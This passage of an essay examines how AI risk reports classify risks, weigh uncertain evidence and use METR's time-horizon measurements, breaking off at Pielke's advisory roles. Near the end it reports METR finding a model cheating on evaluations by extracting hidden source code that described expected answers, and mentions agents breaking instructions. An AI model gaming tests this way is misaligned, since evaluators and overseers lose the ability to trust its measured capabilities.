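*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the report in which the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI proposed the UN's scientific panel, classifies risks by who or what AI might harm. Its main headings are individuals, politics and society, the economy, and the environment. The Advisory Body's members considered it "a fool's errand" to draw up a complete list of AI's risks for all time, and thought it more useful to ask who is vulnerable.

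The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI wrote openly that framing risks by vulnerability "can shift the focus of policy agendas from the 'what' of each risk" towards the people and places in danger, and towards the question of who should be accountable. It could say so because its job was to make recommendations, and it made seven. But if a taxonomy can shift policy agendas in a report with recommendations, it can presumably do so in one without them.

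The Advisory Body uses children as its worked example. It starts from what children need rather than from a type of AI failure, and arrives at research on their development, strict data protection, compulsory assessments of how AI systems affect them, and products designed with their input. Someone starting from "malfunctions" would think of few of these measures.

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI also polled 348 experts from 68 countries. Asked about kinds of harm, 78 per cent were concerned or very concerned about damage to the integrity of information, but fewer than half were as concerned about AI systems acting in unintended ways. Of the 188 who gave usable answers about who might be harmed, 46 named the global South and 43 named marginalised communities. Opinions differed by region and gender, so a panel with different members might well have named different victims. The Advisory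 Body concluded that policy agendas could miss the concerns of whole groups unless those groups were represented.

Classifying risks by who is harmed does not identify what went wrong. A child upset by a fake nude image and a child dependent on a chatbot are both vulnerable, but helping them requires quite different measures.

In its *Preliminary Report*, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI sorted its findings mostly by area of life, into seven domains such as economic implications and human rights, rather than adopting the scheme as a whole. One domain does combine autonomy with child safety, which makes the victims easier to find than in the International AI Safety Report.

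### Looking at the whole system

A week after the 2025 International AI Safety Report came out, Dobbe (2025) of Delft University of Technology criticised its whole approach in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*. The paper draws on system safety, a branch of engineering that has dealt with software in dangerous settings for decades. Practitioners in this field hold that safety is a property of a whole system, including the operators, their instructions and the organisation around them, so nobody can establish it by examining one component.

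A component's reliability therefore does not determine whether it is safe. A facial recognition system may work perfectly and still help a government persecute a minority. A weather model may often be wrong without endangering an aircraft, because pilots are trained for sudden changes and receive fresh measurements. Dobbe believes that the 2025 report confuses safety with the reliability of a model's output.

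Dobbe traces part of the problem to the glossary, which defined a "system" as one or more AI models combined with components such as user interfaces or content filters. This definition leaves out the people who use the system, so adding a filter looks like a safety measure, while working procedures, compulsory staff training and outright bans fall outside it.

Dobbe also objects to the phrase "unintended harm", which the report used for malfunctions. The phrase refers to users who meant no harm, but most users cannot recognise a defective model, let alone correct it. Once a defect is known, the developer can foresee the harm even if the user cannot. Dobbe worries that focusing on users' intentions could shift responsibility to people who had little control over the harm.

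The 2026 edition, which Dobbe informally reviewed, partly meets these objections. Bengio and colleagues list system safety analysis among the methods for assessing risks and devote a section to making society more resilient. Their executive summary still does not mention system safety, an omission Dobbe criticised in 2025.

System safety is no more neutral than the three-class scheme it would replace. If safety can only be judged in a particular setting, nobody can declare a model safe for every setting, and Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms. Dobbe also suggests that a simpler system may be the logical choice in many safety-critical settings. A developer of general-purpose models would therefore have good reason to prefer the three classes.

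### Separating causes from subjects

The MIT AI Risk Repository, which Peter Slattery and colleagues launched in 2024, classifies risks by both cause and subject. Its first version collected 777 risks from 43 existing frameworks. The classification by cause records whether a human or an AI system was responsible, whether the harm was intentional, and whether it arose before or after the system's release. The classification by subject has seven domains, including misinformation, privacy and security, and human-computer interaction. A user can therefore look up every privacy risk without first deciding whether hackers or careless developers are the main problem.

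This is useful, but the categories of cause are still rather coarse. A risk that results from competition between companies or a gap in the law has to go under "human", "AI" or "other", and a legislator would learn little from any of these labels.

The IPCC's sixth assessment defines risk as the potential for adverse consequences for human or ecological systems, "recognising the diversity of values and objectives associated with such systems". This wording allows for disagreement about what counts as adverse. The definition covers risks from climate change itself and from human responses to it, such as a dam that generates clean electricity but floods a village, or a policy that fails to achieve its aim.

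The AI equivalent would be to count the harm that AI policies might do among the risks. Bengio and colleagues warn against acting too early and note that making people work without AI could deprive them of its benefits. But these points appear in discussions of policy, and neither fits into any of the three classes. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI comes closer by listing "underuse of AI" among the economic risks. A taxonomy with such a category would give opponents of regulation more support, and they would have a fair case for including it.

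### One death, seven descriptions

Suppose a lonely fifteen-year-old talks for hours every night to a companion chatbot, an AI product designed for emotional conversation. After some months the teenager mentions wanting to die. The chatbot replies warmly but does not suggest getting help, and the teenager later dies by suicide. The table applies each scheme to this invented case.

| Scheme | Named cause | Responsible party | Responses suggested |
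|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | A person who used the chatbot to harm the teenager, if there was one | That person | Prosecution, account bans |
| Malfunction | The model failed to recognise a crisis | The developer | Better training, filters, testing before release |
| Systemic risk | Widespread emotional reliance on chatbots | Nobody in particular | AI literacy, long-term research |
| Structure (Zwetsloot and Dafoe) | Competition for users' time and attention | Legislators and regulators, who set the rules for all companies | Legal liability, common limits on addictive features |
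| Vulnerability (UN High-level Advisory Body on AI) | A child's exposure to a product unsuited to children | Companies and schools | Child impact assessments, age-appropriate design |
| System safety (Dobbe) | The combination of an agreeable model, an isolated user and no emergency procedure | The companies that could have foreseen it | Human help in a crisis, redesign or withdrawal of the service |
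| MIT AI Risk Repository | Overreliance and unsafe use, unintentional, after release | The human or the AI system, depending on how one codes the case | Warnings, time limits, monitoring after release |

Bengio and colleagues discuss such deaths as a systemic risk, in the section on human autonomy. They reason that mental health affects people's ability to form accurate beliefs and act on their values. This is true, but it is an odd way to describe a suicide. The mitigations in that section are mostly for people who trust AI too much or lose skills by relying on it, and none covers what a chatbot should do when a user talks about dying.

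Classifying the death as a malfunction instead may not work, because Bengio and colleagues define reliability as how far a system functions as its developer or user intended. A companion that keeps an unhappy teenager talking all night may be doing just what its developer intended, so it could be dangerous in Dobbe's sense while reliable in theirs. The tests they cite, in which chatbots responded inconsistently to prompts about suicide, do look like a reliability problem.

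Bengio and colleagues report that around 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 490,000 people, show signs of an acute mental health crisis. But they find no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental health problem, and people who are already vulnerable tend to use chatbots more. The cause given in each row of the table is therefore less certain than the table suggests.

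American legislators have mostly treated chatbots' effects on young people as a matter of child safety. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, Ambrose (2026) reports that they have introduced nearly a hundred state bills on chatbot safety. Many of the bills borrow age checks, content restrictions and bans from social media regulation. Ambrose considers these ineffective and would prefer transparency, parental controls and safeguards against specific documented harms. So people who agree on the category can still disagree strongly about the response. But the category still limits the debate, because neither age checks nor parental controls would help a depressed adult.

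The IPCC's definition, which includes the risks of responses, would add one more consideration to every row. Some studies have found that chatbots reduce loneliness, and specialist ones can bring small to moderate improvements in managing depression. A ban might prevent some deaths but leave other people without support they value, and an assessment using the IPCC's definition would have to examine both effects.

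### What "safety" means and who gets consulted

"Safety" is also a category, and it affects whom governments ask for advice on AI. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) compare three meanings of the term. The broadest, the Safety Conception, defines AI safety as research aimed at preventing or reducing any harm from AI. Under the Catastrophic Conception, it mainly concerns catastrophes that future systems might cause, and under the Engineering Conception, it must use the methods of safety engineering.

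They think that most researchers would accept the broad meaning if asked, but that many act as if a narrower one were correct. For instance, one widely used definition of the field emphasises "long-term and long-tail risks", which marginalises bias, privacy and misinformation.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini choose between the meanings by asking what the concept is for. It should explain why work already called AI safety belongs together, and it should help to reduce harm. They argue that the broad meaning does both better. Methods for interpreting models or making them harder to attack apply to ordinary harms as well as to catastrophes. A language model produces hate speech and bomb instructions for much the same reason: its training data contained both. Limiting the field to catastrophes would separate problems with a common origin.

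To test the meanings in practice, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities, each organised around one of them. In the catastrophic community, governments consult people who know how to prevent future disasters and leave out experts on present harms. The engineering community excludes philosophers and others who don't use engineering methods, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini consider especially unwise for autonomous AI, because traditional safety engineering has never dealt with anything like it. Under the broad meaning, governments consult anyone who knows how to reduce harm from AI. In the chatbot case, these would include child psychologists, whom a panel on catastrophes would have little reason to invite.

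Some people fear that catastrophic risks would lose priority under the broad meaning. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that these risks would lose only their automatic priority. A community that ranks projects by how much they reduce harm will still choose work on catastrophic risks if that work reduces harm more effectively than other work. If it does not, prioritizing it makes people less safe.

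Harding and Kirk-Giannini's reply works for the community they describe, but they define that community as one that ranks projects by merit. Real funders have to guess, and they may well favour projects with visible results. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that technical work on existing systems is much easier to do and to assess. A broad field could therefore shift towards studying present harms even if preventing a catastrophe would do more good. Some people may want a separate field for catastrophes for this reason, and their position is more defensible than Harding and Kirk-Giannini allow. The argument for consulting a wider range of experts is stronger, because a government can hear from both groups without deciding which deserves more money.

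Even the broad meaning of "AI safety" excludes much of the work on power, legitimacy and justice for people whom AI has harmed. Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept that these questions are often not about reducing harm. Someone who objects to a handful of companies making decisions for everyone may have no complaint about safety. A report on "AI safety" will tend to present that objection as a risk of harm or leave it out.

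### Are categories only filing devices?

A defender of the three classes could reply that authors have to put each risk somewhere, and that a careful reader can look in more than one place. The 2026 International AI Safety Report gives this reply some support. Bengio and colleagues refer readers from one section to another, for example from accidental failures to deliberate attacks that make AI systems fail. In a separate chapter, they present many risk management methods as suitable for several kinds of risk. A minister can still respond to a systemic risk with a product liability law.

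The disagreement between Ambrose and the sponsors of the state bills also shows that a category does not determine a policy. Abandoning the three classes would not make a report neutral, because any alternative also points towards particular responses. The vulnerability scheme points towards protection for particular groups, and system safety points towards simpler AI.

But people also use taxonomies to find risks. Bengio and colleagues themselves list them among the methods for identifying risks, and write that they can be a starting point for working out which risks matter in a particular field. A company that uses a taxonomy as a checklist is more likely to overlook a risk that has no heading in it.

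Even a careful reader can miss a relevant passage if they don't know to look for it. In most governments, different departments deal with criminals, product standards and children, and a busy official will read the part that seems relevant. An interior ministry official will find the ministry's responsibilities collected under malicious use, but an official in charge of child protection would have to guess that the passage on suicide is under "risks to human autonomy".

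## How much evidence is enough: value judgements inside the findings

Officials who find the right section will want to know how sure its authors are. The authors might write that an AI model helps novices make biological weapons, that it could help them, or that nobody has shown that it does. Evidence about such dangers is rarely conclusive, so the authors have to decide when it is strong enough for a warning. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether anyone can decide this without judging how bad a mistake would be.

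### The argument from inductive risk

Inductive risk is the risk of wrongly accepting or wrongly rejecting a claim. The philosopher Richard Rudner set out the best-known argument about it in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their work, but no evidence makes a hypothesis completely certain, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be, which is an ethical question. Rudner concluded that scientists have to make value judgements to do science.

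Rudner compared testing a drug with testing a batch of belt buckles. It takes very strong evidence to justify claiming that the drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but a modest sample is enough to claim that a machine has stamped the buckles properly. The statistical reasoning is the same in both cases, but the drug requires stronger evidence because a mistake about it could kill someone, which is unlikely with a faulty buckle.

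In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), the philosopher Heather Douglas showed that scientists make such judgements long before the final verdict. One case was a 1978 study of rats that ate dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product. Pathologists counted the tumours on slides of the rats' livers. A pathologist working for the US Environmental Protection Agency re-examined the slides in 1980, and a panel funded by the paper industry did so in 1990 and found fewer cancers. Some slides are ambiguous. Counting them as cancer makes a false alarm more likely, and counting them as harmless makes it more likely that people will keep swallowing a poison. An assessor who reads only the total can't see how the pathologists resolved those cases.

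To keep this argument from becoming an excuse for bias, Douglas's *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009) allows values an indirect role, in deciding how much uncertainty is acceptable, but no direct role as reasons for believing a claim. An expert who dreads a pandemic may therefore ask for less evidence before issuing a warning, but must not raise the estimated probability to get a law passed.

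### The same evidence, opposite wording

Suppose a group of experts has to decide whether to write that a new model gives terrorists dangerous help with biological weapons. They all think there is a 5 per cent chance that it does. Let C be the harm from a false alarm, such as a needless restriction that prevents medical research, and let L be the harm from missing a real danger.

If p is the probability that the danger is real, treating the claim as established has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, and treating it as unproven has an expected cost of p × L. The warning is the better bet when

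p × L > (1 − p) × C, or in other words when p > C / (C + L).

Two experts put the probability that a model is dangerous at 5 per cent. One thinks that missing the danger would be 50 times as bad as a false alarm, which puts the threshold for a warning at 1/51, or about 2 per cent, so 5 per cent is enough. The other thinks it would be only 10 times as bad, which puts the threshold at 1/11, or about 9 per cent, so 5 per cent is too low. The first will want to write that the model is dangerous, and the second that the evidence doesn't support this.

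They agree completely about the science. At a probability of 5 per cent, the verdict changes when L is 19 times C. They cannot determine by experiment whether the ratio of L to C is above or below 19, because it depends on how they weigh deaths in an unlikely attack against the benefits of research that a restriction might prevent.

### Can experts give the probability and stop there?

One reply is that experts should write "5 per cent" and let governments decide what to do about it. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey defended this position in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956). He thought that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses at all, because people use the same hypothesis for different purposes. For example, the claim that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus needs stronger evidence if the vaccine is for children than if it is for animals,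 so a laboratory cannot give a single verdict that suits both uses.

AI policy illustrates Jeffrey's point. Suppose a disaster would do 100 units of harm. A ban on the model would prevent all of it, but would do 10 units of harm if the danger were not real. L is then 10 times C, and the threshold is 9 per cent. A duty to report incidents would prevent only half the harm of a disaster, but would do just 1 unit of harm if the danger were not real. L is then 50 times C, and the threshold is 2 per cent. A probability of 5 per cent is therefore enough for the reporting duty but not for the ban. So the two ratios that divided the experts can also arise for one minister considering two policies, and calling the danger either "established" or "unproven" will mislead that minister about one of the two policies.

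Often, though, experts can't give a precise probability. Gregor Betz, who defended value-free science in *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013), advises them to weaken each claim until hardly anyone could reasonably doubt it. They can give a range, write that something is possible, or admit that they don't know. Betz's model is the IPCC, which uses terms such as "very likely" for a probability of at least 90 per cent and "very unlikely" for one of at most 10 per cent. A claim with enough hedging is about as safe as the everyday facts everyone relies on, so the consequences of a mistake no longer affect whether to accept it. Conditional findings apply a similar idea to policy options by stating what would best serve a goal without endorsing the goal.

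Rudner had anticipated the basic reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 5 per cent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 5 per cent, and has had to decide that the evidence for this was good enough. This is a rather weak objection to Jeffrey, because a person can have a degree of belief without first accepting a hypothesis about it. But it is stronger against a committee, because someone has to decide when the authors have read enough studies to print a number, and whether a disputed experiment should affect it.

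Katie Steele objects in *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments* (2012) that even a scientist with perfectly clear beliefs has to translate them into the terms that the advisory body provides. Suppose an expert's estimate runs from 4 to 12 per cent. On the IPCC's scale, "very unlikely" means at most 10 per cent and "unlikely" means at most 33. The first term may understate the danger and the second may overstate it, so the expert has to consider which error would be worse. Both terms also sound reassuring, even though 4 per cent would justify a warning if a missed danger were 50 times as bad as a false alarm.

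Climate scientists get many of their probabilities from computer models that large teams have built over decades, as Eric Winsberg describes in *Values and Uncertainties in the Predictions of Global Climate Models* (2012). The builders spent more effort on getting some things right, such as global temperature, than on others, partly because of what people cared about. These choices affect how well the models predict different quantities, and therefore the probabilities. No one can now list all of these choices, let alone correct for them.

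Hedging can also mislead. In 2007 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. It stated that this range left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica, because scientists didn't understand it well enough to give a figure. The claim was careful and correct, but someone planning a sea wall might well have taken 59 centimetres as the worst case, though it excluded perhaps the most worrying part of the problem. In 2013, when the IPCC included an estimate for the ice, its highest figure was 82 centimetres.

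Leaving the final choice to politicians doesn't solve the problem either. The thesis *Climate science advice and values* examines a model in which scientists describe several policies and policymakers pick one, and finds that inductive risk still arises. This seems right, since the scientists must already have decided which claims about each policy had enough support to include.

Betz's defence still partly holds, because authors don't have to declare a danger established, and a range leaves more of the decision to a minister than a verdict does. But a range of 1 to 10 per cent includes both of the thresholds above, so the minister still can't tell whether a warning is justified. The authors also have to choose whether to open the paragraph with the 1 or the 10. Reporting probabilities makes the value judgements smaller and moves many of them to earlier stages of research, where they are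 harder for outsiders to find.

The climate scientists Gundersen interviewed would mostly side with Betz about the ideal. They treat keeping values out as a regulative ideal, one to aim for without expecting to reach it fully, both in public debate and in their advice to policymakers. But given their views on moral responsibility and policy relevance, they may well decide how much evidence is enough without regarding that as a value judgement. If so, asking assessment authors whether they kept their values out will not reveal much.

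### Two verdicts on a weedkiller

In 2015 two respected bodies assessed the weedkiller glyphosate. In March the World Health Organization's International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans". In November the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that it was unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard.

The two bodies have different jobs. IARC asks whether a substance can cause cancer at some level of exposure. Its categories rank the strength of the evidence, not the size of the danger, and glyphosate is in the same category as red meat and night shifts. EFSA advises governments on whether farmers may use a product, so it has to ask whether the substance is likely to harm people at the exposures they face. In the same assessment, it set a safe daily intake of half a milligram per kilogram of body weight. A substance that can cause cancer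 may not cause it in people who eat tiny traces of it.

This explains only part of the disagreement, because EFSA also judged the evidence of hazard differently. IARC relied on published research, whereas EFSA also used unpublished studies from manufacturers. IARC considered the products that farmers spray, while EFSA assessed glyphosate alone. For tumours in mice, IARC's experts gave weight to tests for a rising trend across doses. EFSA's experts put more weight on direct comparisons between treated and untreated mice, most of which were not statistically significant, and on how often untreated mice develop such tumours. Trend tests can detect faint effects that direct comparisons miss, but relying on them will probably produce more false alarms.

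Neither body recommended a policy, but each verdict was useful to one side. In 2017, California used IARC's classification to add glyphosate to its list of chemicals known to cause cancer, and the EU renewed the chemical's licence.

AI risk assessors face the same choice. They can ask whether a model is capable of helping someone make a weapon, which resembles IARC's question, or how likely this is in practice, given how many people would try, what equipment they have and what safeguards the developer has added. The first question is easier to test in a laboratory, and a "yes" will usually come sooner.

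### How the AI reports word uncertain dangers

Bengio and colleagues put the problem of thin evidence at the centre of the 2026 International AI Safety Report, and call the choice between acting early and waiting the "evidence dilemma". In the formula above, acting early risks C, which they describe as "entrenching ineffective interventions", and waiting risks L, which they describe as leaving society open to serious harm. This makes C sound like a mere nuisance, but a rule that delays a good cancer drug by two years could lead to many deaths. Anyone who has such rules in mind will want stronger evidence before acting. The 2025 edition had at least added that early measures might turn out to be unnecessary.

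The United Nations panel describes a similar dilemma in its executive summary. Policymakers need evidence, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act. The passage doesn't mention any downside to acting too early. A government that based its view of the trade-off on it would set C close to zero, and would then find almost any evidence sufficient.

Bengio and colleagues divide their risks into those already causing documented harm and those that are "more uncertain but could be severe". This is a fair description, and it prevents people from dismissing a risk just because it hasn't happened yet. But "could be severe" describes only how large the harm might be. To decide what to do, a government also needs some idea of how likely the harm is, and "more uncertain" could mean anything from one in three to one in a million.

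In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards after their tests "could not rule out" that the models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This standard requires evidence of safety. The same authors use a different standard for mental health, where they look for evidence of harm and find no clear evidence that chatbots cause particular problems.

"We found no evidence of danger" and "we could not rule out danger" can describe the same lack of data. Suppose 50 novices in a trial try to carry out a dangerous procedure with a chatbot's help, and all of them fail. The true success rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent, because at that rate all 50 would fail around one time in twenty. The researchers could therefore report either statement. A smaller trial would make both easier to defend, so poor research can support a warning or a reassurance,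 depending on which statement the researchers prefer.

There is good reason to use the stricter standard for weapons, since a pandemic could kill millions of people. Safeguards also cost much less than keeping a model off the market, so it makes sense to require little evidence before adding them. Needlessly restricting chatbots that reduce loneliness would take away their benefits. These value judgements are sensible, but the summary presents only their results.

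On mental health, the UN panel instead writes that chatbots' agreeableness "has been linked to" severe incidents and deaths. This doesn't strictly contradict Bengio and colleagues, since a link isn't necessarily a cause. But a parent who read only the UN's sentence would probably be more worried than one who read only Bengio and colleagues' version.

The United Nations panel promises a "balanced" analysis, which it defines as evaluating data "without undue bias towards optimism or pessimism". That is a reasonable rule for estimating a probability, but it doesn't cover how to weigh the risk of a false alarm against the risk of missing a danger. The two experts who both arrived at 5 per cent were equally balanced in this sense, and they still disagreed about whether to issue a warning.

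It also doesn't specify what standard they should apply. The panel notes that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents, which plan and act with little supervision, will follow instructions. The same is true of a bridge staying up, although engineers can give a very low probability of collapse. The panel's stronger point is that people have already seen agents break instructions. Elsewhere in the summary, it uses "may" for both good and bad outcomes: AI agents may bring significant economic benefits, and the gap between capabilities and safety methods may lead to catastrophe. Both statements are hard to dispute, as Betz would wish, but they give a government little help in weighing the benefits against the risk.

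Bengio and colleagues hedge similarly about progress up to 2030, writing that it could plausibly slow, continue or accelerate dramatically. Elsewhere they try to go further, using new research from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute to offer more specific scenarios and forecasts in the 2026 edition. This is closer to what Jeffrey wanted, but they still have to decide which forecasters to ask and what to ask them.

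### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

Politicians and companies often call for AI policy to be "evidence-based". Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell object to how people use the phrase in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), arguing that governments will systematically neglect some risks if they demand too much evidence before they regulate. Tobacco companies spent decades calling for more research into whether smoking caused cancer, and they benefited from the delay.

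They also argue that the available evidence is lopsided. AI companies decide what to disclose about their own systems, some harms are much easier to measure than others, and unprecedented harms have no record to study. A high standard of proof will therefore delay regulation of diffuse or future harms more than regulation of harms that can be counted.

They propose that governments start with policies that produce evidence. They list 15 such policy goals, including requiring companies to register and document their models, and protecting whistleblowers. These are closer to the reporting duty in the earlier example than to the ban. A false alarm does little harm, so weak evidence is enough to justify them.

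Rishi Bommasani and 19 colleagues are more sympathetic to the phrase in *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (*Science*, 2025). They want policy to reflect scientific understanding rather than hype. They ask, for instance, how much risk AI adds to what people could already do with a search engine. But they accept that calls for evidence can become an excuse for delay, and they too want policy to help produce evidence faster. They suggest encouraging companies to test models before release, requiring more transparency about safety practices, monitoring harm after release, and protecting outside researchers who look for flaws.

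The two papers are close on practical measures and disagree mainly about what to do by default while the evidence is still coming in. Casper and colleagues worry more about missed dangers, while Bommasani and colleagues give more attention to rules that respond to imaginary dangers. Casper and Bommasani both belong to the writing group of the 2026 International AI Safety Report, so the report's own authors disagree on this question.

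Their common ground shows a weakness in the evidence dilemma. The dilemma is framed as a choice between acting early and waiting, but some of the most useful measures are ways to gather more evidence. A government that sees only those two options may reject a cheap reporting requirement because it doesn't yet have enough evidence for a ban.

Policies that produce evidence aren't neutral. Documenting every model may be expensive for a small company, and an agency set up to look for risks will probably find some and ask for powers to deal with them. People who oppose regulation in general have reason to resist such policies. Demanding strong evidence before adopting them isn't neutral either, because it favours whatever companies are doing now.

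### Half an hour or a whole day of work

The choice of what to measure can shape an assessment for decades. INGSA (2023), an international network for people who advise governments on science, notes in a case study that the headline findings of the IPCC's first five reports all concerned average global temperature. In the 1980s, some researchers wanted to study how particular societies cope with their local climate instead, which would have directed attention to local risks. The scholar Chris Russill attributes the focus on global temperature partly to the new global computer models and partly to American energy politics.

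The closest AI equivalent to global temperature is the "time horizon", a measure devised by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. foxphilip's explainer *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* calls METR's chart of these horizons a key reference for the International AI Safety Report. To make the chart, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI agent and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 per cent horizon as the task length at which the curve predicts a 50 per cent chance of success. The 80 per cent horizon is the length at which it predicts an 80 per cent chance.

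Estimates at 50 and 80 per cent success can be far apart. For OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, METR's estimates were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 per cent and 25 minutes at 80 per cent, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. METR assumes that the logarithm of the odds of success falls by the same amount each time the task doubles in length. Going from 50 to 80 per cent raises the logarithm from 0 to about 1.4 and shortens the task by a factor of 5.5. Extending the curve to 98 per cent raises it to about 3.9 and shortens the task to little more than a minute.

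Nobody should take that last figure literally. One of the method's developers at METR (2026) explains in a note on its limitations that the curve has too few parameters to fit high success rates separately, and that measuring a 99 per cent horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of lengths. But the developer also points out that some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98 per cent of the time, and 2 hours 17 minutes is the wrong figure to use for that work.

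For other purposes even 50 per cent is too strict. A criminal who sends an agent to attack a thousand companies may be happy with ten successes. Retrying the same task helps only up to a point. On tasks close to its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third, so endless retries would get it to roughly two thirds. But the criminal can move on to another company. A low success rate is therefore the right threshold for judging some kinds of misuse, and a high one for judging whether a hospital can rely on the system. The choice depends on how bad a failure is, and for whom, as with the drug and the belt buckles.

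Bengio and colleagues write that agents can "reliably" complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. This fits the standard of an 80 per cent success rate. At their evidence cut-off in December 2025, METR's estimate for the leading model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, was 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50 per cent success rate. Both figures are legitimate, but the second makes an agent seem more like a junior colleague than a handy assistant.

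The figures also went out of date quickly. In February 2026, the month the Safety Report appeared, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 and put it at around 12 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with answers a computer can check.

| When | What was measured | Success rate | Length of task for a person |
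|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 80% | 25 minutes |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% | about 12 hours |
| November 2026 | Best public models, new tasks | 50% | up to 27 hours |

Most of the gap between the report's half hour and November's 27 hours comes from the change in success rate, so it doesn't show that AI improved more than fiftyfold in under a year. At a 50 per cent success rate, the increase since December was between five and six times, and part of it may come from the new tasks.

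A trend stays useful longer than a single figure. The United Nations panel reported in July that the length of tasks AI systems could complete had been doubling every four to seven months. Applying that rate to the December figure gives about 14 to 32 hours for November, which includes the 27 hours that METR found. Kinniment and colleagues now put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

The individual estimates are also very uncertain. METR's 95 per cent confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. A cautious official planning for 66 hours and a sceptical one planning for 5 could both cite METR.

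The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much the method affects the results in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent under every variation tried, but the horizons themselves were less stable. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47 per cent, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

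Equal multiples may not represent equal progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The rise that Bengio and colleagues chose to report, from under 10 minutes to half an hour, falls largely within the easier range, so it may sound more impressive than it was. The 50 per cent figures for the same period covered a harder range.

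Evaluators also have to decide how to score cheating. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR warned that the measured horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. Counting cheating runs as failures makes sense for an employer who wants the work done properly, but for someone worried about cyberattacks, breaking into the test demonstrates a skill that matters.

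All of these figures come from tidy tasks with clear criteria for success. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) instead examines how the company's own staff use coding agents. Without human help, the agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that take people two to four hours, as Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. They completed 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed three quarters of the complex coding tasks in one area. The agents therefore succeeded about half the time on real research tasks that take people a few hours, while the comparable figure on METR's new tasks was up to 27 hours.

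The technologist Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap is much larger at 80 per cent success. Naam's extrapolation from benchmarks gives a frontier time horizon of 26.7 hours in September, which is 133 times OpenAI's own central estimate of about 12 minutes on real work. The comparison relies on converting a separate index of AI capability into time horizons, and critics have objected that staff may sometimes delegate impossible tasks. Both problems could exaggerate the gap, but their effect would have to be enormous to explain all of it.

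METR has begun to test less well-defined work too. It asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Whoever writes the next assessment could therefore report, with good evidence, that AI agents can do more than a day of skilled work or that they can be trusted with about 12 minutes of it. The first finding would help a minister who wants emergency powers over AI companies, and the second would help one who wants to wait. The longer figure is probably closer to the truth for a minister worried about hackers, because hackers can check automatically whether an attack has worked and try again elsewhere, while the shorter figure is probably closer for a minister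 planning to replace civil servants.

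## When describing responses becomes stealth advocacy

Ministers who accept that a danger is real will want to know what they can do about it. Both AI reports describe many possible responses, from testing models before release to teaching people how chatbots work, and their authors must choose which ones to include and how favourably to describe them. If they favour one policy because they want governments to adopt it, while assuring readers that they prescribe nothing, they are engaging in what the American political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. calls stealth issue advocacy.

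### Pielke's four roles

Pielke developed the idea in *The Honest Broker* (2007), a book about how scientists should advise governments. He distinguishes four roles, which a critical review in American Scientist (2008) explains using his example of a visitor who asks where to eat. A pure scientist tells the visitor only what a healthy diet consists of. A science arbiter, like a hotel concierge, answers the visitor's questions. An issue advocate steers the visitor to a favourite restaurant. An honest broker provides information on all the restaurants, so that the visitor has more to choose from.

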